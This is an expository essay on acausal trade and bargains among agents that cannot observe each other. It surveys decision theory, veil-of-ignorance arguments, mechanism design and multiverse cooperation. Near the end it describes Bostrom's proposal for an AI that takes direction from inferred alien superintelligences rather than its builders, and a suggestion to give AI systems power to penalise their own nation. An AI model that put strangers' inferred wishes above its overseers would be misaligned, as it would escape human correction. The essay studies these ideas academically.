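Both are positive exactly when P(Alice) / P(Bob) is between 1/r and r. With r = 10, neither agent can be more than ten times as likely as the other. The condition is the same whether their probabilities are close to 1 or one in a trillion.

| Prior probabilities (r = 10) | Alice's expected gain before updating | After updating |
|---|---|---|
| Both certain to exist | +9 | +9 |
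| 1/2 each, independent | +4.5 | +4 |
| 1/2 each, never both | +4.5 | −1 |
| 1/1,000 each, independent | +0.009 | −0.99 |
| 1/1,000 each, always together | +0.009 | +9 |

Whether Alice and Bob exist together is irrelevant before updating but often decisive afterwards. If only one of them can exist, Alice can infer from her own existence that Bob doesn't, so no value of r makes the deal worthwhile for her after she updates.

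Unequal gifts allow deals between agents whose probabilities are further apart. Suppose Bob gives k units for every unit Alice gives. Before updating, both expect to gain when P(Alice) / P(Bob) is between k/r and k × r. With k = 100 and r = 10, Alice can be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 times as likely as Bob. The less likely agent compensates by giving more when it does exist, and raising k can make a deal possible at any ratio until that agent runs out of resources. If Bob has only 500 units and Alice gives 1 unit, the deal fails once she is 5,000 times as likely as he is. She could offer less than 1 unit, but Bob would then get less in return for his 500 units.

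Changing the exchange rate helps much less after the agents have updated. No rate works unless the probability of Bob given Alice times the probability of Alice given Bob exceeds 1/r². With r = 10, the product must exceed 1/100. For two independent agents who each have a probability of 1/1,000, the product is 1/1,000,000, so no rate works.

In a companion post, *Acausal trade: full decision algorithms*, Armstrong pictures the parties to the bargain as "waiting souls" who negotiate before the universe begins. He has them weight each agent's values by its probability of existing, because under equal weights an agent would keep its full weight as its probability fell towards zero and then lose it all at zero. Under his rule, Alice and Bob both give in exactly the range where equal gifts help them both. Outside that range, only the less likely agent has to give. If Alice is more than r times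 as likely to exist as Bob, he gives to her and receives nothing from her. An agent that joins only when it expects to gain would reject these terms.

Armstrong models agents that consider only what exists by making each agent's values depend on its existence. Theorems in a world without Alice then have no value, even to the waiting soul that represents her. Her expected gain becomes r × P(both exist) − P(Alice), which is positive under the same condition as when she updates. So if Alice refuses the deal, her refusal doesn't show whether she has updated or doesn't care about worlds without her.

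### Caring only about the actual world

In an exchange with Wei Dai, a critic of UDT took the second position. The critic didn't care what happened in possible worlds other than the actual one, and so might as well have updated. Wei Dai answered with counterfactual mugging, arguing that someone who expects to meet Omega should want their future self to care about the world where the coin lands the other way, because this makes them better off now. He conceded that UDT might be too alien for a person to adopt even if they wanted to.

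His answer works before the toss, when the critic can't tell which world will be actual. But it gives the critic no reason to start caring about worlds that were ruled out before the critic first considered the question, which always include any world where the critic was never born. It therefore supports only the early commitment that Armstrong also recommends.

The critic was uneasy about the position for a different reason. If the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics is right, countless similar people all believe that their own branch is the real one. The critic thought we must either adopt "I only care about the world that I am actually in" as an ethical principle or risk behaving bizarrely for rewards in other universes. Even the principle may be hard to state precisely, since nobody has enough evidence to work out exactly which world they are in.

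An agent could also care somewhat about worlds without it. Wei Dai has considered this possibility, using a version of Omega's game in which the prize is only $101. A fully updateless agent still pays $100, for an expected gain of 50 cents, but an agent that gives the other world less than about 99% of the weight of its own refuses. For Alice, let w be the weight she gives to theorems in worlds where she is absent, with 1 meaning that they count in full. Giving is worthwhile when

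r × [P(both exist) + w × P(only Bob exists)] > P(Alice).

Setting w to 1 gives the result before updating, and setting it to 0 gives the result after updating. If a fair coin decides which of the two exists, the condition reduces to w > 1/r, so w must be greater than 0.1 when r = 10.

### When the deal could still pay

Armstrong allows three exceptions, one of which involves simulation. If somebody had simulated both agents before creating either, the simulated agents could have negotiated and gained by it. The agent that later exists still gains nothing by agreeing, but it may be unsure whether it is the simulation.

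Suppose a fair coin will create either Alice or Bob. A predictor first simulates Alice and, if the simulated Alice gives, arranges for Bob to give if he is created. With r = 10, giving gains her 0.5 × 10 = 5 units if she is the simulation and loses her 1 unit if she is real. If she treats her other run's choice as fixed, as a CDT agent would, she should give when her credence in being simulated is above 1/6. This result still assumes she cares about theorems in Bob's world.

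Another exception arises when a large network of agents has adopted the bargain and will enforce it. If Alice would lose 20 units whenever the network caught her refusing, she would do better to give 1 unit as long as the chance of being caught was above 5%. Armstrong doesn't think this undermines his argument, because Alice would then be responding to an ordinary incentive. The enforcers also have to exist and be able to reach her, so merely possible agents couldn't enforce the bargain.

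Finally, modal realism, the view that all possible worlds are as real as ours, might be true. Bob would then exist somewhere, and if Alice cares about what happens there, dealing with him is ordinary acausal trade. Armstrong sees no philosophical difference between another world and a part of our own world that no signal can reach. P(Alice) and P(Bob) would measure how much of reality contains each agent, and r × P(Bob) − P(Alice) would tally theorems actually gained and lost. Weighting infinitely many worlds would still be difficult.

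### Whose prior?

So far Alice and Bob have agreed about both probabilities. Armstrong doubts that possible agents could share a prior, and asks how much effort they would have to spend excluding logically impossible agents.

Alice and Bob can disagree somewhat about their chances of existing and still reach a bargain. If each thinks they are five times as likely to exist as the other, both still expect to gain from equal gifts when r = 10. If each thinks they are 20 times as likely, no exchange rate will satisfy both, because Alice wants more than 2 units from Bob for each unit she gives, and he is willing to give less than half a unit. People who disagree like this can often compare their evidence, but waiting souls have none, because they are supposed to bargain before anyone has observed anything.

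Treutlein also assumes a common prior in his model of cooperation across a large universe, but his agents update on their own type (their values and situation) before they assess a deal. What they can gain depends on these updated beliefs. For instance, nobody can gain from trade if everyone is certain that all the other agents are of their own type. He leaves differing priors to future work and warns that they could reduce the gains further or break the analysis completely.

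### Veils of ignorance

Political philosophers have long asked what people would agree to if they didn't know who they would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes John Rawls's theory of justice, in which free and equal persons choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their personal characteristics and their social and historical circumstances. John Harsanyi had used a similar device in 1955.

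Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about how to choose behind the veil. Harsanyi's chooser thinks she is equally likely to end up in any position and maximises expected utility. Rawls's chooser uses maximin, which selects the arrangement whose worst position is best. Suppose one arrangement gives two people 100 and 10 units of well-being, and another gives them 40 and 30. Harsanyi's chooser prefers the first because its average is 55 rather than 35, while Rawls's prefers the second because its worse-off person gets 30 rather than 10.

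The difference would be much larger in a bargain among possible agents. Harsanyi's method extends naturally to them if their prior probabilities of existing replace the equal probabilities. Maximin needs no probabilities, so it would avoid the dispute over priors, but an agent with a one-in-a-trillion chance of existing could then determine the terms by being the worst off. Once the pool includes every conceivable set of values, almost any arrangement will be terrible for somebody in it. Rawls did not propose using maximin this way, since his parties know that they exist.

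*Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance* (Gustafsson and Mogensen, 2025) discusses two objections to admitting merely possible people. Admitting them gives a say to people whom the principles will never govern, and it seems to require comparing a person's life with never having existed, which may make no sense. Alice and Bob can avoid the comparison by ranking worlds, as the woman Prometheus created could, but the first objection still applies because someone who will never exist is helping to set the rules.

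Restricting the veil to people who exist also causes a problem. Gustafsson and Mogensen imagine a first generation that can either save for descendants, who would be much better off, or save nothing and have no descendants. The parties behind the veil reason that they must be the first generation, because they can't be people whose existence depends on what they are about to choose. If they are self-interested, they will therefore choose to save nothing.

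Gustafsson and Mogensen propose that the parties follow EDT and treat their choice as evidence about which principles govern society, rather than as a cause. A party that chooses saving should then think it may belong to the richer second generation, while remaining certain that it exists.

That leaves the question of how to count a generation that might not exist. In one of their examples, the first generation gets 5 units of well-being if it doesn't save and 1 if it does. Saving also gives an even chance of a second generation of the same size, which would get 13.

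| How the parties assess their position if they save | Value of saving | Value of not saving |
|---|---|---|
| Each generation is equally likely, and each is judged on the assumption that it exists | (1 + 13) / 2 = 7 | 5 |
| Each combination of a generation and a chance outcome is equally likely | (1 + 13 + 1) / 3 = 5 | 5 |
| The two chance outcomes are equally likely, then each generation within an outcome | (7 + 1) / 2 = 4 | 5 |

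Gustafsson and Mogensen favour the method in the last row because, when choices come in sequence, the other two can lead to plans that leave everyone worse off whatever happens. Waiting souls might reach yet another verdict. If they gave never existing a value of 0, they would save, since the expected total is 1 + 0.5 × 13 = 7.5 from saving and 5 from not saving. But Gustafsson and Mogensen doubt that it makes sense to compare existing with never existing in this way.

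owencb noticed a likeness between counterfactual trade and agreements behind a veil. If people traded with a large enough set of counterfactual partners, their interests might converge on something like an average. But a partner would count only to the extent that it was also willing to trade, and would count for more if it had more power to affect the world. Rawls's veil hides how powerful each party is so that this can't influence the terms.

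Even if everyone would have agreed behind the veil, it is unclear why that should bind anyone now. Ronald Dworkin (1973), in *The Original Position*, wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because you didn't know its value, and on Tuesday you discover it is valuable. Nobody can fairly force you to sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because you would have agreed on Monday. Dworkin accepts that hypothetical consent can matter in other cases, such as a transfusion for an unconscious patient who would have wanted it at the time.

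His objection is convincing against the claim that Alice owes Bob something because she would have promised it. A defender of UDT can instead claim that giving is the policy with the best results under the prior. The painting example would be closer to Alice and Bob's bargain if a buyer would have paid you $100 for the painting had it turned out to be worthless, but only if she predicted that you would sell it to her for the same price if it turned out to be valuable. Your willingness to sell would then have earned you $100 in the world where the painting was worthless, but this gives you a reason to sell now only if you still care about that world.

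Dworkin also distinguishes antecedent interest from actual interest. Before a race, it is in your antecedent interest to back the horse at the best odds, even if it loses. Keeping the bargain may be in the antecedent interest of the soul that represents Alice. Once Alice exists, keeping it is in her actual interest only if she cares about worlds without her or has a good enough chance of sharing a world with Bob. Unlike Alice, who did not yet exist at the time of her bargain, the owner of the painting existed on Monday and could have been asked.

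### Insurance at the age of ten

In a 2024 debate about whether civilisations could insure each other against disaster, one participant imagined a society of selfish people who each have a one-in-ten chance of becoming very rich, for example by owning a galaxy. At age ten, each child can promise to pay a millionth of their wealth if they become rich, in return for very good health insurance if they don't. A galaxy like ours has at least 100 billion stars, so the premium would be around 100,000 stars. The participant thought the deal would be excellent for everyone.

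The other main participant had objected that insurance pools don't admit a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. The first participant replied that the smoker could have joined at ten, before he started smoking. People do sometimes buy life insurance early for this reason, and the first participant blamed the lack of more general schemes on irrationality, legal obstacles and adverse selection, where the people most likely to claim are also the most eager to join.

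The children expect to profit on the day they sign, so Armstrong's argument gives them no reason to refuse. Any who turn out poor will also still exist to receive the health care. This would be a pre-existence bargain only if a lottery decided which one of ten possible children was born. The other nine would never have medical bills, so the one who was born could honour the bargain only by promoting something those nine would have wanted in a world without them.

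Even for children who exist, the deal depends on nobody knowing whether they will be poor. If a child could find out by thinking for a minute, they would do best to check in private and join only if they were going to be poor. If every child did this, the pool would have no money. The objector compared such offers to a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print, and thought an agent should ask whether the deal is worth more than the information it has to ignore. Armstrong's agent faces a similar choice when it can commit itself before working out 17 × 19. Everyone may prefer a binding deal made in ignorance to no deal, but each needs some assurance that the others are ignorant too.

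The objector still denied that paying requires an earlier commitment. On this view, a fortunate civilisation considers all the branches of history, none of which is labelled as the real one, and prefers that civilisations in lucky branches give up a little to help those in unlucky ones. If an agent chooses this way, it doesn't matter that the insurance comes late. But the agent must care about the unlucky branches, and if those branches are real, the case falls under Armstrong's exception for worlds that really exist.

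### When the parties exist at signing

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers parties who all exist and know each other but don't know how they will fare. The main example concerns the United States and China before an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI progress speeds up greatly. Each has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. Without a deal, the winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1.

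Forethought assumes that both countries care about the order of magnitude of what they get, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. An even gamble between 10,000 units and 1 is therefore worth the same to each country as a guaranteed 100, and each would much prefer a guaranteed 5,000. The surplus in the table is what remains of the 10,000 units after each country has received just enough to make it indifferent to gambling.

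| Probability that the United States wins | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

Both sides gain from an even split as long as one side's probability of winning is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, some deal is still possible, but it has to favour the likely winner. If both sides update rationally on the same information, the expected surplus can only shrink as they wait, because a shift in the probability towards 50% adds less to the surplus than an equal shift away from 50% removes. Both sides therefore do best to agree on terms early, and once one side has won, the loser has nothing left to offer.

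The two countries gain from sharing the 10,000 units because they are averse to risk, which is a different source of gain from Alice and Bob's. Sharing doesn't create more units, and if both countries valued every unit equally, an even split would be worth practically the same as the gamble. The loser still exists to receive its share, so neither country has to care about worlds in which it doesn't exist.

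Existing parties can also prepare to enforce the agreement. A country that discovers it is winning will be tempted to break the agreement, and neither country can appeal to a higher authority. Forethought suggests that the two could grow at the same pace so that neither could win by a single betrayal, give AI systems the power to penalise their own side for defecting, or jointly build an independent force to police the deal. These mechanisms are untested, and Forethought is unsure whether they would work. Alice and Bob cannot build anything together, so their bargain depends entirely on how well they can predict each other.

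Signing early is risky even for parties that exist, because they may later realise that they reasoned badly, which is different from regretting a sensible gamble that they lost. For deals between individuals, Forethought considers capping the share of future resources that anyone can stake, perhaps at 10%, and adding clauses that void a deal if an agreed future AI model judges that it was poorly conceived. Nobody drafts the agreement between Alice and Bob, so each would have to guess both the size of the gifts and the safeguards the other would have insisted on.

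## What must agents know to coordinate with agents they cannot observe?

Fair terms are only one of the things Alice has to guess about Bob. She needs a reasonable idea of five things before a deal is worth making, and she can't ask him about any of them.

| What Alice needs to know | How she could find out |
|---|---|
| How common agents like Bob are | Physics, biology and the fact that she exists herself |
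| What Bob wants, and what she could make for him | Reasoning about which goals evolution and culture tend to produce |
| Whether his choice depends on hers | A simulation of him, a proof about his program, or evidence that they think alike |
| What he believes about her | Working out what someone with no information about her would expect |
| Which terms he will treat as fair | Looking for rules simple enough for strangers to arrive at separately |

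If Alice is 50% sure she is right about each of these five things, and they are independent, she is only about 3% sure she is right about all of them. Bob's gift would then have to be worth more than 32 times what she gives up. With the tenfold gains in the earlier examples, she would need to be about 63% sure of each.

### Possible versions of a player

Game theorists could model players who are uncertain about one another long before anyone wrote about acausal trade. In Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players, I–III* (1967), each player assigns probabilities to the possible versions of every other player, called types, which may differ in what they want, what they can do and what they know. The model treats the game as if the players' types were drawn from a single probability distribution and each player then learned only her own. Only one type of each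 player exists, but the analysis includes the rest because the other players can't rule them out.

Friedenberg and Meier connect the choice of which types to include to the players' history before the game. Two people haggling over a house, for example, know roughly what kinds of buyer and seller there are. Alice and Bob have no shared history, so they may not have the same types in mind.

A type that an agent could have had, but doesn't, can affect what the agent gets. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example with one seller, one buyer and one object. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller, and either $100 or $20 to the buyer. Each trader knows only their own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. Myerson calls a trader "weak" if they would accept a wide range of prices (the $0 seller and the $100 buyer) and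 "strong" otherwise.

Suppose a mediator asks the buyer and seller for their values and sets a price halfway between them. If the buyer is honest, a weak seller who tells the truth sells for $10 or $50 and expects $30. If she claims the object is worth $80 to her, she sells for $90 half the time and expects $45, so she will lie and the plan fails.

The mediator has to make it less attractive for a weak seller to pose as strong. Under one plan, two weak traders deal at $50. When only one trader is strong, the mediator sets the price at the strong trader's value and cancels the sale one time in six. A weak seller then expects $33.33 whether or not she lies, so she has no reason to lie.

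Now suppose the actual seller is strong and the actual buyer is weak. They could share a gain of $20, but the plan cancels the sale one time in six to deter a weak seller from posing as strong, even though no weak seller exists. How often it must cancel depends on how likely a weak seller seemed. If each trader thought the other was 90% likely to be weak, the same prices would work only if the plan cancelled about 36% of these sales. If each thought the chance was 40% or less, the plan would not need to cancel any.

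Other plans also keep everyone honest, and the two types of seller disagree about which is best.

| When exactly one trader is strong | Strong seller expects | Weak seller expects |
|---|---|---|
| Sale goes ahead 5/6 of the time, strong trader gains $0 | $0 | $33.33 |
| Sale goes ahead 5/8 of the time, strong trader gains $10 | $3.13 | $28.13 |
| Sale goes ahead 1/2 of the time, strong trader gains $20 | $5 | $25 |

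A strong seller would prefer the bottom plan and a weak seller the top one. But if the seller asked for the top plan only when she was weak, the buyer could infer her weakness from the request and hold out for a lower price. Myerson (1983), in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, describes this as a dilemma for anyone who designs a plan while holding private information. The information may affect which plan she prefers, but she can conceal it only if her choice doesn't depend on it. His answer is that every type should propose the same plan, so that the proposal reveals nothing. The existing seller therefore has to propose a plan that the non-existent one would also have proposed, and its terms are a compromise between them. Mylovanov and Tröger (2026), in *Neutral Optimum in Private-Values Settings*, show that in a large class of cases, Myerson's solution works as if the possible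 types settled their differences like traders in a competitive market.

The strong seller in this example updates on everything she knows and may not care at all about worlds in which she is weak, but she still has to give way to a counterfactual version of herself because the buyer can't tell which of them he is facing. The relevant probability is also easier to specify than those in a pre-existence bargain, since it is the credence of an actual buyer.

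The theory doesn't carry over completely to agents who never meet. Alice sends Bob no reports, so she can't lie to him, but he also can't adapt his gift to her. Unless he can work out which Alice exists, he has to choose one policy for all the Alices he thinks possible. *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (Myerson, 1984) extends the approach to bargains in which both sides have private information. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2020) finds that a simple bargaining procedure leads to Myerson's solution, but in its model the private information comes out, or at least becomes checkable, by the time the parties carry out the agreement, which never happens for Alice and Bob.

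### Choices as evidence of other choices

Bob's choice might depend on Alice's without either of them simulating the other. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) starts with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must each reply C or D without talking to one another. Replying C gives each of the other 19 people $2, while replying D gives the person replying $5. They also learn from the letter that the organiser chose them because they think alike about odd problems like this one.

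Replying D pays a participant $5 more whatever the others do, but everyone gets $38 if all reply C and only $5 if all reply D. Under EDT, she should treat her own reply as evidence about the others' replies. Suppose the probability that each of the others replies C is higher by d if she replies C than if she replies D. By replying C, she then gives up $5 but expects to gain $38 × d from the others. C is better when d is above about 13 percentage points, so EDT can favor C even if the participants aren't exact copies.

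Oesterheld argues that we are in a similar position if the universe is very large. For example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering may have already removed most of it nearby. With the same effort, she can either do 1 more unit of good by her own values or create an art-loving society worth 100 units to agents elsewhere. Somewhere else, an art lover with little left to improve could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. If the two reason alike, each one's choice to help the other is evidence that the other helps too.

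It helps that we have never observed the art lover, because our own choice may be some of the best evidence we have about a civilisation we have never seen. Our own choices add little to what we know about people on Earth, since we usually have plenty of other evidence about how they behave.

The beneficiary doesn't have to be able to help the helper in return, either. The suffering reducer might benefit a civilisation that can't help her, because doing so is evidence that agents who can help her but whom she can't help will be just as generous.

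The argument still has demanding conditions. The other agents must care about what happens in our part of the universe, and we must be able to learn something about their values and promote them without giving up much. Oesterheld suggests learning about their values from evolutionary psychology and the study of how cultures change. The correlation must also extend to agents who want different things, because agents with identical goals have nothing to trade. He thinks it does, on the grounds that how well someone reasons has little to do with what they want.

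### When correlation is worth acting on

With 2,000 other participants instead of 19, a correlation of about an eighth of a percentage point would be enough to justify C. Treutlein's model shows why almost any correlation would not be enough in a vast universe. In the letter game, the participant loses nothing when others choose C, but in a large universe, many agents share her values. If they reason as she does, they will also give up some of what she wants to help strangers.

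When the number of agents is large, what she does in her own corner hardly affects her total. For a compromise to benefit her, it must satisfy

P(other type) × gain from each of them > P(own type) × loss from each of her own,

where the probabilities are her beliefs about a typical agent elsewhere, after taking account of her own type. If there are two types and each can give up 1 unit to provide the other with 10, she gains when she thinks that more than 1/11 of agents, or about 9%, are of the other type. Making the universe bigger increases both sides of the condition equally, so it makes no difference.

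Treutlein argues that the same probabilities can include doubts about whether other agents reason similarly. These doubts can greatly raise the share of agents with different values needed for cooperation to benefit an agent. Suppose her choice is ten times better evidence about agents who share her values than about agents who don't. Agents with different values must then make up more than half the population, because most of the agents she "controls" would share her values and be giving away things she wanted.

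A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing theirs alone. In this model, that means everyone pursues their own goals. Treutlein instead uses the dependency equilibrium, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. It is a joint set of beliefs about what everyone will do, in which each agent's action has the highest expected utility given what that action implies about what the others will do. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one example. But Treutlein proves that any outcome everyone prefers to a Nash equilibrium can be a dependency equilibrium, so the concept allows cooperation but doesn't determine which form it should take.

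Alice and Bob also face a circularity that nobody has resolved. To choose, Alice needs to know what Bob will do given each of her choices. Bob is trying to work out the same thing about her, and the answer may depend on how she has decided to respond to him. She therefore can't finish forming her beliefs before she starts choosing. Max Daniel, a reader of Treutlein's draft, gave this circularity as one of his reasons for doubting that the idea has practical implications for humans.

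### Why uncertain partners give less

In their earlier deal, Alice and Bob each gave either 1 unit or nothing. When agents can choose how much to give, uncertainty reduces trade twice. If Alice becomes less confident that Bob exists, his gifts count for less, so she is willing to give less. Bob reasons the same way about Alice. Each then has a partner who is less likely to exist and who would give less if they did. Armstrong calls this a "double decrease". The effect also works in reverse, so each member of a larger network gives more.

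Treutlein reproduces the effect with two types that have equal resources and can spend them on either type's goals. Each extra unit spent on a goal adds less value than the one before, and the size of the effect depends on how quickly these returns diminish. In the table, resources total 10,000 units, and value is either the square root of the resources spent on a goal or the logarithm of one plus those resources.

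| Belief that another agent is of the other type | Share given away (square root) | Gain from trade (square root) | Share given away (logarithm) | Gain from trade (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 85% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 7% |
| 1/100 | 0.01% | 0.005% | 1% | 0.4% |

With square-root returns, lowering the belief from 1/10 to 1/100 divides the gain by more than 100. With logarithmic returns, which Treutlein takes from a model by Eric Drexler, it divides the gain by about 18. Whether agents with weak beliefs can trade much therefore depends on how quickly their returns diminish.

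The beliefs in the lower rows can arise even when neither type is rare. In Treutlein's example, both types are equally likely under the prior, but each treats its own existence as evidence that its own type is common, which alone can shrink the trade.

### Agents nobody can anticipate

Alice also has to consider what Bob could know about her. He might have estimates of how often life begins and what it tends to want, and might have run some simulations, but he has no information about her in particular. If she is a very unusual agent, he will give her kind almost no weight, and her existence won't change his estimate because he can't observe her. Her existence may convince her that agents like her are more common than she thought, but only agents like her can make that inference, so only they will trade more as a result.

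Armstrong concludes that unusual agents gain less from acausal trade and have less reason to take part. In his example, a large human population with shared goals is about to put one person in charge of everything, and her way of making decisions happens to be unrelated to everyone else's. Distant agents base their treatment of humanity on what a typical human would do, so she can keep everything without changing how they behave. She has even less to lose if her goals are also unusual.

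Humanity couldn't plan to exploit this loophole by deliberately choosing an odd ruler, because typical humans would be making the plan and distant agents could predict it. The argument is also weaker if the ruler might be in a simulation, although Armstrong doubts that a simulator would learn much from someone so atypical.

Other barriers can reduce the number of partners. Agents may have goals that no arrangement can jointly satisfy, or incompatible ideas of what is fair. Designers may deliberately build agents that refuse to trade acausally. Armstrong thinks that there may be no trade at all if every agent is odd enough. However, the number of agents may be so enormous that some trade still happens. Under Treutlein's condition, a larger population helps only if it changes the proportions, for example by ensuring that a decent share of agents are compatible partners.

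### Where a shared prior could come from

Harsanyi's single distribution ensures that Alice's beliefs about Bob are consistent with his beliefs about her. But Armstrong doubts whether possible agents could share a prior, and that doubt applies here too.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes idealised agents for which a shared prior requires almost no extra assumptions. Conventional models separate a learning agent from its environment, but these agents have beliefs about whole universes that contain them, so each predicts its own actions along with everything else. If an agent thinks another agent probably runs a similar program, then learning what it will do itself changes its prediction of what the other will do, and it chooses as an EDT agent would.

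This leads to an "embedded equilibrium", in which every agent does the best it can given how similar the agents really are. In the subjective version, each agent does the best it can given what it believes about those similarities. These agents are certain to approach the subjective version if their initial beliefs give some probability to the universe they are in, a condition known as a grain of truth.

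To meet the condition, Meulemans and colleagues give the agents a simplicity prior like Solomonoff's. This prior also gives the agents a reason to expect other agents similar to themselves. A universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because the same code can describe both.

The framework shows that agents can predict each other consistently without an endless chain of "she thinks that I think". But this result depends on assuming the right prior, and the agents' predictions become accurate because they keep observing what happens. Alice will never observe Bob, so the result gives no guarantee about a single exchange of gifts between strangers.

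### Too many strangers to model

Critics of acausal trade think that Alice's position is worse than these models suggest. There are far more possible agents than atoms in the visible universe, so even a superintelligent AI couldn't work out what each of them would do. Any particular partner might make up less than one part in 10¹⁰⁰ of the total. Different agents' demands may also conflict, as Omega's and No-mega's did. One might want Alice to leave an apple in a place that another wants left empty. Pascal's wager has the same weakness, since the many possible gods make incompatible demands.

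One answer is that an agent can coordinate with a distribution of partners, as an insurer sets premiums without predicting who will crash. She only needs to estimate what agents tend to want, and opposing demands will roughly cancel. This works if some values are much more common than others. For instance, evolution might often produce concern for offspring but almost never concern for having apples in particular places. Treutlein warns that possible values probably form a continuum, and that sorting them into a manageable number of types could miss problems that appear only when the full range is considered.

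The distribution also affects which favours are worth doing. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common types, and each agent can produce 1 unit of what its own type wants, give 10 units to another type chosen at random, or produce something that every type, including its own, values at 0.9 units. If everyone adopts the same policy, Alice gets an average of 0.001 units from each distant agent under the first policy, about 0.01 under the second, and 0.9 under the third.

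Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, thinks that trades between two specific partners are an inefficient way to deal with unseen civilisations, and that it makes more sense to look for norms that nearly all of them could accept. His main candidates are norms about boundaries, which separate a living thing, a home or a society from whatever is outside it. People generally agree that you should ask before entering someone's house, and he suggests that civilisations might similarly agree to ask before visiting each other's planets. On this view, moral philosophers have been working on the problem for centuries without describing it in these terms.

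Critch also argues that civilisations don't need to simulate one another to agree on a norm. Suppose every member of a group will follow the norm if they can prove the following sentence, Q: "If it is provable that we all follow the norm, then we will."

Suppose each member of a group has the rule "follow the norm if Q is provable", where Q is the statement "if it is provable that everyone follows the norm, then everyone follows it". If it were provable that everyone follows the norm, Q would be provable too, because a conditional is true whenever its second half is true. Everyone would then follow the norm under the rule. This argument proves Q, so everyone does follow the norm. The underlying result is called Payor's Lemma. This approach avoids simulations inside simulations, but each member has to know that the others have the rule, and members can't check this if they can't see each other's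 programs.

Shared norms reduce how much Alice has to know about any one partner. She still needs evidence about which norms strangers share, and all her examples come from one planet. Critch strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and obey such norms. A civilisation that knew it was the most powerful of all might see no benefit in them, although it could rarely be certain that it was.

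### Choosing the terms

Partners who agree on everything else could still fail to cooperate if they expected different terms. Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal.

In his example, Alice has 10 units of resources, Bob has 5, and both are certain to exist. Each unit that either of them uses for theorems is worth 1 to Alice. Sculptures have diminishing returns for Bob, so producing a value of x for him in either place takes x²/2 units. Without a deal, Alice gets a value of 10 and Bob gets about 3.16.

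Bob's first few sculptures take few resources to make in any location, so making them all in one place is wasteful. In the Nash solution, each agent spends about 1.85 units on sculptures and the rest on theorems. Alice ends up with 11.31 and Bob with 3.84.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 10 | 3.16 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 11.31 | 3.84 |
| Largest simple total | 14 | 2 |

In the last row, the two add up their values and maximise the sum, which leaves Bob worse off than he would have been alone, so he has no reason to take part. Oesterheld proposes putting everyone's values on a common scale and then having everyone maximise the same weighted sum. Treutlein agrees that everyone must maximise the same sum, because otherwise they could all gain by rearranging who makes what. But he adds that standard ways of setting the scale, such as giving everyone's values the same variance,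 can still leave somebody worse off than with no deal.

Nash's rule avoids this, since it considers only outcomes in which everyone gains. It also doesn't require anyone to compare theorems with sculptures, because if Bob measured his values in units half the size, every product would double and the same outcome would still have the largest product. The rule follows from a few plausible axioms, which makes it a reasonable Schelling point, though not the only one. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. In this example the two rules differ by less than 0.01 for either agent, but in other cases they can differ much more.

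A bigger difficulty is deciding what "without a deal" means for agents who never negotiate. The natural baseline is that everyone pursues their own goals. Another is that everyone threatens the fallback that would most improve their bargaining position, even if it harms others. Treutlein shows that bargaining from these threats can produce an outcome worse for someone than the natural baseline.

Groups of agents might also prefer a separate deal among themselves. When two agents cooperate, they can harm a third by drawing resources away from things the third happened to benefit from. Treutlein finds cases in which every deal that improves on the natural baseline for everyone would give some group a reason to leave. He proposes a different baseline that guarantees a stable deal, but agents who cannot observe each other would then have to agree on that baseline too.

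### An AI that takes instructions from strangers

In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) considers building an AI that wants to follow the lead of agents it can't observe. He intends this as a fallback for people who are about to create a superintelligent AI and can't work out how to give it good values. He hopes that some AIs elsewhere in the universe have values close enough to ours to be worth obeying.

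In one version, the AI searches its own model of the universe for alien superintelligences. It estimates how each would reply if it saw a screen describing the AI's situation and requesting a program for the AI to run, then acts on those estimates without sending any message. Its designers would need to define a superintelligent agent well enough for the AI to recognise one in a world model it hasn't built yet. They would also need to specify the counterfactual, because hardly any alien AI will ever see such a screen.

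The replies would conflict, so the AI needs a way to combine them. Bostrom suggests running the programs that the aliens specify in secure compartments and letting the programs negotiate a joint proposal. If each AI had one vote, an alien AI could gain influence by making copies of itself, so he would count only AIs that arose independently of any other. An alien AI would still have some incentive to prevent rivals from arising.

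The designers could also filter for AIs likely to be friendly to humans. They probably couldn't define friendliness directly, but they might be able to define something that correlates with it. For example, if they believed that AIs descended from brain emulations were friendlier than AIs produced by a process like natural selection, they could tell their own AI to listen only to the first kind. Bostrom uses this only as an illustration and doesn't endorse the belief.

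Another version uses acausal trade. The designers build the AI to want other AIs to make a "cookie", a small object such as a particular data file, in their own regions of space. The AI can't satisfy this desire alone, but any alien superintelligence can make a cookie with almost no resources, in exchange for some influence over what the AI does in its own region. The cookie must be easy for a superintelligence to guess, hard for a civilisation at our level to guess, and unlikely to be made by accident.

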